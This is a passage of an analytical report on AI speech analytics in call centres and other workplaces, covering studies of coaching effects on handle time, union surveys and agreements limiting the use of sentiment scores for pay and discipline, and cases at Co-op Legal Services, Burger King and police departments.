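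The feedback could have made calls either kinder or more forceful. It included instructions to stop insulting customers and to give complete information, which borrowers would presumably welcome. It also taught workers to be more persuasive, and collections would rise whether the new wording helped people plan their payments or frightened them into paying. Tong and colleagues suggest that the company, its workers and its customers may all benefit, but they measured only the money collected. To find out whether borrowers benefited, researchers would have to compare complaints, new missed payments and debts to other lenders among the four groups' borrowers several months later.

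## Speech data in the hands of trainers at a European pension manager

While Omega's workers got their corrections by email, speech analytics software at a large European pension manager sent its results to human trainers, who decided what to pass on. Fouarge and colleagues estimate that this arrangement shortened the average call by about a minute.

The call centre's workers answer questions about retirement, bereavement, divorce and other events that affect a pension. They typically have a vocational qualification or a bachelor's degree. Fouarge and colleagues first say the company manages more than €500 million, and later more than €540 billion. The second figure is far more plausible, since they compare the company with very large funds such as Japan's government pension fund.

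### From three calls to every call

All but the most experienced workers had a one-to-one training session of 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Each team had its own trainer, a former call-centre worker, who prepared by listening to three of the worker's recent calls and writing a report on them. Trainers picked the calls at random or by length and skipped any they thought unsuitable. Both trainers and workers told the researchers that the three calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about which calls were chosen.

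A trainer who listens to three calls is also unlikely to spot trouble with an uncommon topic. Calls about unemployment, for example, take 15 minutes on average, longer than calls on any other topic, but make up only 1% of the total. Three random calls would include at least one about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³), while software that analysed 200 calls would find about two.

In 2023 the company introduced a trained classifier that labelled the transcript of every call by topic and by good or poor communication techniques, using categories the company had defined in advance. It also measured the time spent speaking, in silence and on hold. Trainers saw the results on dashboards. Workers could not open the dashboards, but trainers sometimes showed them charts of their progress. In an early account of the research in IAB-Forum, the magazine of a German employment research institute, one trainer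 said that telling a worker they said "okay" too often could take five weeks to have an effect, but that with a chart there was a clear improvement after one week.

### Five teams and three starting dates

The trainers of teams one and two got the data on 1 May 2023, and those of teams three and four on 17 July. Team five's trainer got it on 1 November, after the study period, so this team served as the control group. The company had chosen the order in February and told the researchers that it had no particular purpose in doing so. The software also processed calls from before the rollout and calls by teams that were still waiting, so the researchers had the same measurements for every team.

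The data cover 147 workers and 187,839 calls. Fouarge and colleagues give an average of 24,000 calls per worker per month, which can't be right, because at the average length of 508 seconds those calls would take over 3,000 hours. The IAB-Forum article gives 24,000 as the monthly total for the whole department. Workers averaged about 196 calls in each month they appear in the data. The average would be about 116 if all 147 had been there for the eleven months that the paper mentions, but many were there for only part of that time.

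The researchers used an event study, which tracks the gap between two groups before and after a change. Let T(k) be the average handle time, k months after the start, of workers whose trainers have the data, and C(k) that of workers whose trainers don't. If month −1 is the last full month before the start, the estimated effect in month k is

[T(k) − T(−1)] − [C(k) − C(−1)].

If calls became 80 seconds shorter in the first group and 20 seconds shorter in the second, the effect would be −60 seconds. Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affects everybody, such as a seasonal rush of difficult questions. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their trends did not differ to a statistically significant degree in the three months before the start, which makes that assumption more believable but can't prove it.

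Standard regressions can give wrong results when groups start at different times, because they also compare the July teams with the May teams. If the May teams got another 60 seconds faster in July, a real 60-second improvement in the July teams would look like no improvement. Fouarge and colleagues therefore used Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method, which compares each team only with workers whose trainers don't yet have the data.

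This method gives a drop of 92 seconds before adjusting for tenure and 61 seconds after. The adjustment lowers the estimate because newcomers get faster anyway as they learn the job. About 45% of workers in the May and July teams had been there for four months or less, compared with 28% and 8% in their comparison groups. The researchers prefer the lower estimate, which is 9.6% of the earlier average of 636 seconds and has a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 101 seconds.

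### Where the minute came from

Of the 61 seconds, 32 came from less speaking, 23 from less time on hold and 6 from less silence, though the last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Workers put customers on hold to look something up or ask a colleague, so long holds often mean the worker doesn't know the answer. The very long calls shrank most. Monthly averages fell by more than 160 seconds at the top of the range and didn't fall at the bottom.

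Newcomers gained much more than others, as this table shows.

| | Up to 4 months in the job | 5 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average handle time before | 777 seconds | 555 seconds |
| Change | −131 (−17%) | −41 (−7%) |
| Change in speaking | −66 | −29 |
| Change in hold time | −52 | −8 |
| Change in silence | −14 | −3 |

For the longer-serving group, only the changes in total time and speaking time are statistically significant. Newcomers seem to have learned things they previously had to look up. The researchers identified the two topics on which each worker's calls had run longest, after adjusting for the worker's general speed. Newcomers became 149 seconds faster on those topics and 63 seconds faster on the rest. Better-targeted training should produce this pattern, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

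The estimate for newcomers is less settled than the one for experienced workers. In the IAB-Forum article, published six months before the paper, it was 73 seconds, compared with 43 for experienced workers. The estimate for newcomers nearly doubled in the paper, while the one for experienced workers hardly changed. The adjustment for tenure is also crude, because data protection rules allowed the researchers to see only whether someone had been there for up to four months, five to twelve months or longer. A worker in their first week therefore counts as equally experienced as one in their fourth month, although the newer worker will normally improve much faster.

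### Filler words

The software also recorded whether workers used filler words such as "um", hedge words such as "maybe", and diminutives such as "sec" for "second". Among longer-serving workers, the share of calls with a filler word fell by 4.4 percentage points from 52%, and the share with a hedge word fell by the same amount from 42%. The share with a diminutive fell by 3 points, though the evidence is weaker.

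The estimated effects on communication style are about as large for newcomers as for long-serving workers, but the estimates for newcomers are not statistically significant because there were fewer of them. Fouarge and colleagues write in their abstract that the effects were relatively stronger for long-serving workers, though they acknowledge this problem later in the paper.

The drop may also be partly due to calls getting shorter. The software flags a call if it contains any filler word, and a shorter call has less room for one. If filler words come at a steady rate, speaking for 9% less time would by itself lower the share of flagged calls from 52% to about 49%, which is most of the observed drop. The researchers suggest largely the reverse, that calls are shorter because they contain fewer filler words.

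It isn't clear that customers mind filler words. In an appendix to the paper, satisfaction was slightly higher where workers used more of them and lower where they used more diminutives. It did not vary with hedge words. These are only correlations, but they give a trainer little reason to spend a session on reducing filler words. Training people to change how they talk may not improve results, either. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), a trial with volunteer tutors, those who received automated feedback used the recommended conversational techniques more, but their learners' performance on practice tests did not detectably change.

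### Why workers did not take more calls

Workers took about 22 calls a day before the change, and the estimated increase of 0.7 is well within the margin of error. This is no surprise, because they answer incoming calls, and working faster doesn't make customers call more.

Saving a minute on each of 22 calls frees about 22 minutes a day. Workers may have spent that time on emails and administrative tasks, which are also part of their job, but the researchers did not measure this. Otherwise, the company could benefit from shorter queues or from hiring fewer people.

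Calls per day rose by about six at the 75th percentile and fell by about five at the 10th, which the average does not show. The evidence for the fall is weak. Fouarge and colleagues think that the training helped some workers to take more calls in busy periods. But when the total number of calls depends on customers, one worker's extra calls may be ones that a colleague would otherwise have answered.

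### Whether shorter calls are better calls

The company told trainers to get handle time below 600 seconds both before and after they had the software, so the results show that trainers with better data got closer to an existing target. Earlier sections described workers who met such targets by hurrying customers along, so shorter calls alone are not evidence of better service.

The drop in hold time is the most encouraging result, since customers gain nothing from waiting while a worker searches for an answer. But hold time may also have fallen because some workers began to guess when they would previously have checked. The study did not measure whether answers were correct, and a wrong answer about a widow's pension might not come to light for years.

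It doesn't measure repeat calls either. Fouarge and colleagues explain that the company keeps no figures on how often workers solve a problem, because virtually every query gets resolved in the end. But some of those customers may have had to ring three times rather than once. Repeat calls would be hard to spot in the other results, because the phone system assigns calls at random and an annoyed customer who rang back would usually reach a different worker. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that a live AI assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba made customer service faster and improved its ratings without reducing repeat contacts.

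Customer satisfaction at the pension manager rose by 0.44 points from an average of 8.2, but the rise was significant only at the 10% level. Customers rated about 7% of calls, mostly when they were very pleased or very annoyed. Satisfaction rose by 0.46 points for newcomers and fell by 0.30 points for longer-serving workers, though the fall was not statistically significant. Newcomers made up less than half of the workers whose trainers got the data, so it is odd that the overall rise was almost as large as theirs, which makes the overall result look fragile. Still, the ratings make it unlikely that service became much worse, at least in ways that customers could notice during the call.

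### How much five teams can show

The company gave the data to whole teams, each with its own trainer, but the paper calculates its margins of error as if each of the 147 workers had been assigned separately at random. If a team got a new manager, or had a better trainer than the others, the performance of all its workers would change together.

By the paper's calculation, chance alone would produce an effect as large as 61 seconds about three times in 1,000. A stricter test would compare the company's actual assignment of teams to starting dates with every other possible assignment. With two teams starting in May, two in July and one in November, there are only 30 possible assignments. Even if the actual one showed the largest drop of all 30, there would be a one in 30 probability of that happening by chance.

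Team five was also an unusual control group because nearly three-quarters of its monthly records came from very experienced workers who had stopped taking part in the standard training. They had little room to improve, so they were not on the same learning curve as workers in the other teams. Excluding them gives a drop of 65 seconds, which is reassuring, but leaves few workers in the control group.

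Other evidence supports a real effect. Calls became shorter after both starting dates, which one lucky team or one unusual month couldn't easily explain. The result was similar when the researchers compared the May teams with the July teams before the July teams had started. Those teams worked at distant sites, so they were unlikely to pick up tips from each other. Better training data probably made calls shorter, but an effect half as large would not be surprising.

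### Taught better or watched more

Once trainers could see every call instead of three, they observed workers more closely as well as giving them better advice. A worker who knows the trainer will see each long hold may avoid putting people on hold even if the training has taught them nothing. The study can't separate the two effects, because no team had a trainer who saw all the data but gave no better training. Newcomers' large gains on difficult topics suggest that at least some of the effect was learning.

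For *Hybrid human-AI coaching*, Eijkenboom, Fregin and colleagues (2025) interviewed four trainers and 14 workers. Two workers felt that the software monitored them more closely than before, while most liked the more precise feedback. Early resistance over surveillance had given way to more trust by the second round of interviews, five months after the software was introduced. Workers came to see the feedback as more objective and consistent than the trainers' impressions. Trainers had extra work at first, and one complained that some transcripts were missing and others were three weeks old.

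Eijkenboom, Dijksman and Steens (2024) report in *How Do Employees Perceive AI's Role in Performance Evaluation* that workers still wanted a human trainer, whose empathy they valued, and that the software had little effect on their job satisfaction. The second round of interviews would have missed anyone who had already left because they resented the software, so the interviews may make the change look smoother than it was.

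### What a human coach adds

Every team at the pension manager had a trainer, so the study can't show whether workers would have done as well with the software's reports alone. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an earlier set of experiments with two financial technology companies whose software analysed workers' calls and suggested improvements.

The first experiment randomly assigned 429 workers to an AI coach or a human one. The workers sold personal loans to existing bank customers, and both kinds of coach sent them daily emails much like those at Omega, according to Griffith and Mangla's *Coaching with AI in Customer-Facing Roles*. Workers in the middle of the sales ranking gained the most from having the AI coach instead of the human one, while those at the bottom and top gained little.

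Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the weakest workers, generally new hires or interns, got more feedback than they could absorb, while the strongest disliked taking advice from software. Another possibility is that top sellers had little left to learn from any coach.

To test the first explanation, the researchers limited the AI coach's feedback and tried it on another 100 low-ranked workers. These workers improved substantially, which supports the idea of overload. The result also suggests that Omega's trainees, who got around 46 suggestions a day from the software, might have gained even more if they had got only ten.

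The third experiment gave 451 workers from the bottom and top of the ranking either the AI coach, a human coach, or a human coach who passed on the software's findings. Both weak and strong workers did best with the combination, and the weak ones gained more from it. Because the strong workers also improved, a lack of room to improve can't fully explain their poor response to the AI coach in the first experiment.

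The comparison with a human coach alone is cleaner, because both groups met their coach face to face and only one coach had the software's analysis. The comparison with the AI coach alone is harder to interpret because, as Griffith and Mangla explain, the AI coach sent emails, so workers with the combination differed in having a meeting as well as a human coach. People can ask questions in a meeting, and a meeting is harder to ignore than an email. The company, which collected overdue loans, declined to include middle-ranked workers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they need a human coach.

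These results may explain why newcomers gained so much at the pension manager, while weak workers gained so little from Luo and colleagues' AI coach. A trainer with a dashboard can choose the two or three problems worth discussing and leave the rest for later. The four trainers whose teams got the data had at most about 21 workers each, so a 45-minute session with everyone every two weeks comes to no more than about eight hours a week per trainer, plus preparation.

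## Pay, autonomy and appeals in unionised call centres

At the pension manager, speech analytics fed into coaching, and a trainer decided which results to discuss with each worker. In some British telecoms and finance call centres, the software's scores also affect pay. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 700 workers in November 2025 and on interviews with union representatives across eight call centres.

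### What the British research measured

According to the survey, employers constantly record the voices of 81.3% of call-centre workers in telecoms and finance. Pannini and Benassi write that such recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but the figure covers only recording, so the share of workers who get a sentiment score may be much lower.

Workers and their representatives reported that some workers' performance scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Many representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. For example, a program trained on other people's voices might classify an autistic worker's even tone as boredom. Representatives also said that sentiment metrics could change the variable part of pay by up to 40%.

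Union representatives know their workplaces well, but they hear mostly from workers with problems. Their worries about accents also don't show how often the software makes mistakes with accented speech.

Managers and developers usually assure workers that the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Even if that is true, a worker's accent can still lower the score. A program that scores only words, as the Genesys system did, ignores tone of voice but may mistranscribe polite phrases spoken with an accent.

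Some of the drops may have nothing to do with how the worker speaks. O'Brady told Isaacs that AI systems now handle the simple questions, which leaves workers with more complicated calls and angrier callers. Suppose half of a worker's calls are easy and average 90 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 100, while the other half are difficult and average 60, for an overall average of 75. If a chatbot takes over half of the easy calls, the average falls to 70, even though the worker handles the remaining calls as well as before.

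### What a lower score can cost

For a worker with a base salary of £25,000 and £3,000 of variable pay a year, 40% of the variable pay is £1,200, or about 4% of total earnings. The 40% is an upper limit, so many workers will have less at stake.

The loss also depends on the pay formula. If the £1,200 rises in proportion to the score, the fall from 75 to 70 costs £60 a year. If the employer pays the full £1,200 for an average of at least 75 and nothing below that, the same fall costs £1,200. Workers who don't know which rule applies can't judge whether a call's score is worth disputing.

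In their American survey, Doellgast and O'Brady asked members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) how much of their pay depended on individual results. For 47% it was less than 1%, and for about a fifth it was more than 10%. The British worker in the example, with variable pay at 11% of earnings, would have been in that top fifth.

### Freedom to decide what a call needs

Autonomy on a call means being able to choose the wording and pace and decide when to depart from the script. Suppose a man rings to cancel his late wife's phone contract. The script requires a cheerful greeting and a discount offer to customers who want to leave. A sensible worker would drop both, speak slowly and allow some silence. Software that checks for the greeting, the offer, long pauses and handle time could mark the worker down on all four.

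Workers told Dencik and colleagues about milder versions of this conflict. One BT worker knew nearly all the procedures for every product but still had to follow scripts, which made calls longer while managers wanted them shorter. He felt that the use of these systems showed a lack of respect for experienced workers' skill. A worker in Greece said "you are meant to please the system" instead of helping the caller.

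Scoring every call makes departures from the script much easier to detect. Suppose a worker has good reason to ignore the script on ten of 1,200 calls a month. An evaluator who listens to eight random calls has about a 6% chance of hearing any of them, while software could flag all ten.

If each departure from the script counts as a failed call, scoring every call lowers a worker's average score by the same amount over a long period as sampling does. The software takes off less than one point every month. An evaluator who samples calls usually takes off nothing, but in about one month in fifteen a failed call lowers the average by at least 12.5 points. So if an employer looks only at monthly averages, constant scoring needn't penalise good judgement any more than sampling did. Constant scoring narrows autonomy most when managers also question workers about individual calls, or when workers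 get live prompts to return to the script.

American workers had limited freedom even before AI scoring. In the CWA survey, 34% had little or no discretion over decisions such as adjusting a price or issuing a credit, and only 14% had a lot. Yet 68% said that at least once a week they got a call their training hadn't prepared them for, and a script is unlikely to cover all of those calls.

Of the workers who reported high personal stress, 70% had to follow the script word for word or with slight changes, compared with 47% of those who reported low stress. This is only a correlation, but Doellgast and O'Brady also cite a 2007 simulation experiment by Wegge and colleagues, in which people had to serve customers quickly while keeping to a script. Their saliva contained more of a protein that indicates strain. An experiment is better evidence of causation, though a simulation can't show the long-term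 effects of such work.

### Stress, monitoring and performance pay

In the CWA survey, 77% of workers described their personal stress as high or very high, and 24% said they were constantly on prescribed medication for stress or anxiety. Employers recorded the voices of 98% of workers, so recording alone can't explain why some were much more stressed than others. The table gives a few more clues by comparing the two companies with the lowest stress, Companies 1 and 4 in the survey, with Company 6, where burnout was highest.

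| Share of workers | Company 1 | Company 4 | Company 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer captures their screens | 62% | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| Employer monitors their text messages with customers | 5% | 45% | 42% | 28% |
| Eligible for individual or team performance pay | 30% | 29% | at least 66% | 68% |
| Earn over $40,000 a year | 32% | 44% | 97% | 54% |
| Feel emotionally drained every day | 41% | 41% | 62% | 54% |

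Less monitoring may explain the lower stress at Company 1, but not at Company 4, which captured screens and monitored messages about as much as Company 6. Company 4's workers were still no more likely to feel drained than Company 1's. Companies 1 and 4 had by far the lowest shares of workers eligible for performance pay, which suggests that monitoring may be easier to bear when it has less effect on pay.

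The evidence for this is thin, because the survey compares only seven companies and Company 4 supplied only about 120 responses. The companies also differed in other ways. At Company 1, for instance, 19% of workers said customers were frequently frustrated at being passed between departments, compared with 61% overall. Higher pay didn't go with lower stress, since Company 6 paid the most.

The survey dates from 2017, before AI scoring was common. In his 2026 interview with Isaacs, O'Brady said that many call-centre workers were taking medication and that more were going on stress leave. He linked this to the growing share of difficult calls. Employers introduced chatbots and call scoring over roughly the same years, so it will be hard to tell how much stress each causes.

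### A correct score and a fair procedure

Workers can object that a score is wrong. They can also object to the procedure, even if the score is right, because they can't see the criteria, can't challenge the result or had no say in adopting the software. Researchers call this second concern procedural fairness.

Employers have a good argument on accuracy, since software can assess every call and apply the same criteria to everyone. Officially, the employers Pannini and Benassi studied introduced it to make assessment more consistent and objective.

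Workers' experiences partly support this argument. BT workers complained of supervisors who kept changing what they monitored, and workers at the pension manager came to see the software's feedback as more consistent than their trainers' impressions. Someone whose supervisor dislikes them may well prefer to be graded by software. But software can be consistently wrong, for example if it mishears the same accent on every call.

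Consistency also doesn't help workers who can't make sense of their scores. Pannini and Benassi report that unclear criteria leave workers unsure why they lost points and how to improve. This makes the scores less useful to the employer too, since workers can't correct faults they don't know about. In a 1989 study of call monitoring cited by Doellgast and O'Brady, Chalykoff and Kochan found that clear criteria and constructive feedback made workers more satisfied with both the monitoring and the job.

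Employers may reasonably worry that workers who know the criteria will recite the right phrases without giving better service, as some workers described in earlier sections did. But an employer could show workers which passages lowered their score, and how much each criterion counts, without publishing a full list of keywords.

Many British workers know too little about the technology used at work to ask about it. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its members in telecoms and financial services in 2024. According to the union's *T&FS* page, 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. The first figure covers both kinds of awareness, so it doesn't show how many members knew about the technology but not that they could challenge it.

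Representatives often have little influence over the choice of software. Pannini and Benassi found that in many cases employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt it, which left them little say in how it would affect pay or discipline. The CWU got much better terms from Royal Mail, the postal company, in 2020. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Royal Mail must consult the union while a new technology is still at the concept stage. Trials can last no more than 90 days, and their success criteria must be set in advance.

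Early consultation does little good if union representatives don't understand what the employer is proposing. At Parcelforce, Royal Mail's parcel business, a 2021 agreement on software that tracks how drivers brake and corner gives representatives the same training as depot managers. In telecoms, the CWU is still building its knowledge. Connected by Data's *CWU and AI* (2026) describes a project in which several dozen representatives and members attended five sessions to prepare for negotiations over AI.

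### When a manager can change the score

In some of the British call centres, workers can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored negatively, but in others such reviews are hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that a manager's power to correct the software's mistakes was a key influence on whether workers saw their evaluation and pay as fair. Workers appeared less negative about the software where they could challenge its scores more easily.

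This finding is about attitudes, and the researchers don't report how many scores managers changed or whether anyone's pay went up. Review rights also weren't assigned at random. An employer that listens to complaints about scores probably treats its workers better in other ways, which could also make them more relaxed about the software. The finding is still plausible, because workers who can get a bad mark removed have less reason to fear the software that gave it.

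Reviewing every call that software marks as negative would take managers a lot of time. Suppose the software marks 5% of a worker's 1,200 monthly calls, and a manager needs eight minutes to listen to each marked call and write down a decision. Reviewing all 60 would take eight hours per worker, or 120 hours a month for a team of 15, which is about three-quarters of a full-time job. If each worker could instead choose three calls a month to appeal, the manager would need six hours for the whole team.

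Limiting appeals means that some errors will stay on the record. If the software was wrong about 20 of the 60 calls, three successful appeals leave 17 false marks in place. Employers could make appeals more useful by tracking the results. If managers uphold most complaints about a criterion, the employer should suspend it and have someone check it. This would also help workers who never appealed, and the CWU's figures suggest that few workers would come forward on their own.

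Reviewers also need to understand the software, but Pannini and Benassi report that many managers seem to have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms work. A manager can still listen to a call and decide whether the worker handled it well, but that won't reveal whether the software treats one group of workers worse than another. A joint body with access to everyone's results has a better chance of finding out. Under a 2020 agreement, IBM's German company set up an AI Ethics Council that includes AI experts and representatives of management and staff. Doellgast and colleagues report that it discusses employees' objections to AI tools, reviews the tools' recommendations and corrects them if necessary.

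### Managers or software

Dencik and colleagues argue that debates about algorithmic management focus too much on the technology. The workers they interviewed tended to "see through" it to the managers, business model and company culture behind it. A worker at Teleperformance in Greece said the problem was the supervisor, not the computer. Several at BT said lenient managers and micromanagers used the same statistics in very different ways. A BT supervisor said much of the pressure started with the directors, whose priorities changed from month to month and determined what everyone below them worried about.

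If this is right, installing or removing the software would not determine whether a workplace is good or bad. The American survey is consistent with this, since Companies 4 and 6 monitored workers about equally but had very different levels of exhaustion.

Better software gives a hostile manager more to use against a worker. One BT worker said she knew someone senior in human resources who admitted that when managers had it in for somebody, they would "find some way on the system" to get rid of them. A kind manager can do little to help if a formula sets pay directly from the score and nobody has the authority to override it.

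The interviews dealt largely with older measures such as handle time and punctuality, so they can't show whether workers see sentiment scores the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following a company that installs the same software at several sites and lets workers appeal at only some of them, chosen at random.

### Agreements that limit the use of scores

Union agreements can restrict which data managers see or how they use it. American agreements mostly restrict use. At large telecoms companies and airlines, the CWA has negotiated limits on disciplining workers who miss time-based targets, such as average handle time or keeping to the schedule. According to Doellgast and colleagues, the agreements also require companies to use the data mainly for training. Ameenah Salaam told the US Senate in a statement for the CWA that the union's call-centre contracts also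 limit monitoring tools and the use of digital metrics to dismiss workers.

It is surprising, then, that most workers in the CWA survey thought their employer used monitoring mainly for discipline, and that 25% had received formal discipline in the past year. The survey didn't record which workers had such clauses in their contracts, so it can't show how well the clauses work. Some employers may ignore them, or discipline workers for things they don't cover. A ban on punishing slow calls, for example, doesn't protect someone whose transcript lacks a required phrase.

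Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, written by Doellgast and the CWA's research director Nell Geiser, argues that the older agreements still protect workers now that software evaluates tone and scripts. O'Brady is less optimistic because he thinks transcripts make dismissals easier to justify, even where the contract requires just cause.

German agreements go further by keeping individual results from managers. At Deutsche Telekom, management must consult the works council, a body elected by the employees, before it buys new technology. A joint committee then decides whether the risk to workers calls for formal negotiations. Doellgast and colleagues, who draw partly on a 2023 report that Doellgast and O'Brady wrote with two others about AI in contact centres, list several rules:

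- Managers may see performance data only for groups of at least five employees.
- The company may not use speech analytics to monitor employees' emotions.
- Workers can see their own data and choose whether to share them with their team leader, who may not ask for them.
- Agreements regulate when team leaders may listen to calls and for how long.

If four workers score 80 and a fifth scores 50, the manager sees only the average, 74. The manager can tell that something may be wrong in the group but not who needs help. The fifth worker can ask for training or keep quiet. The employer loses some ability to reward or correct individuals, which is the drawback of team grading in the model discussed earlier.

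Workers may also feel pressure to share their scores even when sharing is voluntary. Those with excellent scores have good reason to show them, and once most of the team has done so, a manager may assume that anyone who hasn't has a bad score. The ban on asking reduces this pressure but can't eliminate it.

The company can still use speech analytics to find out what customers keep ringing about, so that it can fix network faults and service problems sooner. Managers told Doellgast and Geiser that service quality had risen and that fewer customers had to ring back. But the managers were describing the company's whole approach to AI, which also included job security and letting workers decide whether to use an AI assistant. Without a comparison company, nobody can tell how much the limits on monitoring contributed.

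In Norway, a large telecoms company and its unions reached a similar result after a dispute over video monitoring in its call centres. The union complained to the data protection authority, which found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy. Relations then improved, and the unions joined a taskforce that restricted the use of speech analytics for identifying individual performance.

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares call centres at two similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway. It concludes that workers' representatives in both countries protected privacy and discretion, but drew on different sources of power, including co-determination rights (which give works councils a say in management decisions), the enforcement of data protection law, and established cooperation between unions and management.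 American unions have weaker versions of all three, which may be why they bargain more over discipline than over access to the data.

In Italy, unions and the telecoms companies Wind and TIM reached similar agreements in 2022, limiting software that matches callers with workers so that the companies can't use it to monitor individual performance. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* describes a 2025 deal at the outsourcing company Konecta Italia as the country's first company-level agreement on AI. It attributes the union's leverage to sector-wide bargaining and laws that require negotiation over new technology.

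Few American workers have such support. In a 2025 survey of US union members, two-fifths said their contracts had provisions on automated management and surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Black, Hispanic and younger members were more likely to report such provisions. Equitable Growth also found signs of a substantial gap between the workplaces where these tools are most common and those where unions bargain over them. Unless the law gives workers without a union the right to challenge a score, their employer decides whether anyone listens to the call again.

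## Co-op Legal Services and the scoring of conversations outside call centres

Employers have begun to score conversations in jobs where workers rely more on their own judgement than on a script. In the summer of 2026, Co-op Legal Services, part of the British Co-op group, started using software to score every call on which its staff advise customers, some of them recently bereaved, about wills, estates and probate (the legal authority to deal with a dead person's property).

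### More than 50 marks for each call

The practice became public on 8 October 2026, when *The Guardian* quoted a whistleblower who called it "oppressive and dystopian". According to a summary of the newspaper's account, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), the software comes from OpenAI and assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. Managers receive pass and fail marks and a percentage score, which they use to analyse employees' performance. Another summary, bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), reports that the system covers dozens of staff and was at most about two months old. The company uses the data partly to increase sales.

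One worker told *The Guardian* anonymously that the monitoring was different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" because the software monitors every word. Staff can be monitored for several hours a day, depending on how long they are on the phone. The worker said the monitoring created a sense of distrust and called it "the thin end of the wedge". John Chadfield, a national officer of the CWU, said that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers".

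The Co-op replied that it didn't recognise the criticism, and that the software supports staff and doesn't make decisions. In Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, says the company can now review all conversations and give staff better-informed coaching. The company also told Rose that it had received no formal complaints or grievances, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative references to the system. It said it was confident of meeting the requirements of its regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

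The two accounts are compatible, because software can influence managers' decisions even when managers make all of them. A manager who listens to a call before raising a low score with the worker has used the software only to help choose which calls to check. But if the manager compares workers' percentages at an annual review, the software has done most of the assessment.

The lack of formal complaints is weak evidence that staff are content, since the system was new and a worker who objected preferred to speak anonymously to a newspaper. But the criticism of the system comes from very few people, so nobody can tell from these reports how many of their colleagues agree.

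### What a transcript can show about legal advice

Suppose a widow rings to ask whether she needs probate for her husband's estate. A language model can use a transcript of the call to check whether the worker gave their name, asked if there was a will, explained the price and described the next step. It can also check whether the worker offered condolences, but not whether they sounded sincere.

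Checking whether the advice was right is much harder. In England and Wales, a house that a couple own as joint tenants passes automatically to the survivor. If they own it as tenants in common, the husband's share becomes part of his estate. The widow may not know which applies to her, and the answer is in the property's title documents. The software can check from the conversation that the worker asked, but not whether the widow answered correctly. A supervisor couldn't tell from the call either, but could open the client's file.

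The link to sales adds a conflict of interest. If the couple owned everything jointly, the widow may not need probate, and the best advice would be not to buy anything. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires the firms it regulates to act in each client's best interests. If one of the 50 criteria is whether the worker offered a paid service, a worker who correctly tells the widow that she doesn't need one could fail it. An employer can avoid this by leaving sales out of the quality score, or by counting honest advice not to buy as a pass.

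Grief also affects how much a caller can take in. Someone whose husband died two days ago may not be able to follow an explanation of inheritance tax. A good adviser might deal with the urgent question and arrange to ring back the next week. Software that marks each call separately could fail the first call for leaving out the tax, even though the two calls together gave the client what they needed.

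A percentage can hide which criteria a worker failed. If all 50 count equally, each is worth two points, so a worker who forgets to give their name loses as much as one who never asks who owned the house. A worker could score 98% on a call and still give the widow the wrong answer.

Small error rates also add up across so many criteria. At the 88% accuracy of the best model in the Dialpad study, about six of 50 marks would be wrong on an average call. Even software that was 99% accurate would make at least one mistake on about 40% of calls (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if its errors were independent. The Co-op's software may be more accurate than the models in that study, but a manager would still need to check the individual marks before relying on the total.

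### Courtesy words in restaurant headsets

Restaurant conversations are shorter, and the criteria for scoring them are simpler. In February 2026, Burger King announced an AI assistant called Patty that connects to the headsets of US restaurant staff. According to Tech Times UK, it can detect phrases such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome". The company was testing the headsets in 500 restaurants and planned to roll the system out more widely in the US by the end of the year.

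Burger King says it wants to help managers understand patterns of service and coach staff, and that it doesn't score employees for using particular phrases. A figure for the whole restaurant would be less intrusive than a score for each worker, but if only two people served customers one evening, a manager could still trace a low count of courtesy words to them. Deutsche Telekom's rule that managers may see results only for groups of at least five would prevent this, though it would also leave many small shifts without figures.

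Software can detect "thank you" far more reliably than it can judge legal advice. The company could use a pilot of this size to test whether customers care about hearing it. It could switch on the courtesy reports in a random half of the 500 restaurants and compare customer ratings and repeat visits between the two halves.

### Police body cameras

Some American police departments use software called Truleo to analyse transcripts from officers' body cameras. Michigan Public (2024) describes how Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, California, looked up a traffic stop that the software had rated as showing a "high degree of professionalism", partly because the officer quickly explained the reason for the stop. Joshi calls it an early warning system that picks up good behaviour as well as bad.

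The case for monitoring is stronger for police officers than for Co-op staff, because officers can search, arrest and use force against the people they talk to. Their cameras record far more than supervisors have time to watch, so misconduct can go unnoticed unless somebody complains.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports "mixed but positive" results from randomised trials of automated review at two large US police agencies. One agency was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform, and its officers had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. The other had no outside oversight, and its officers had more interactions that were highly professional. The researchers think the agencies' circumstances explain why the improvements differed. That is plausible, since a department with a record of misconduct has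 more bad behaviour to eliminate, but two agencies are too few to test the explanation.

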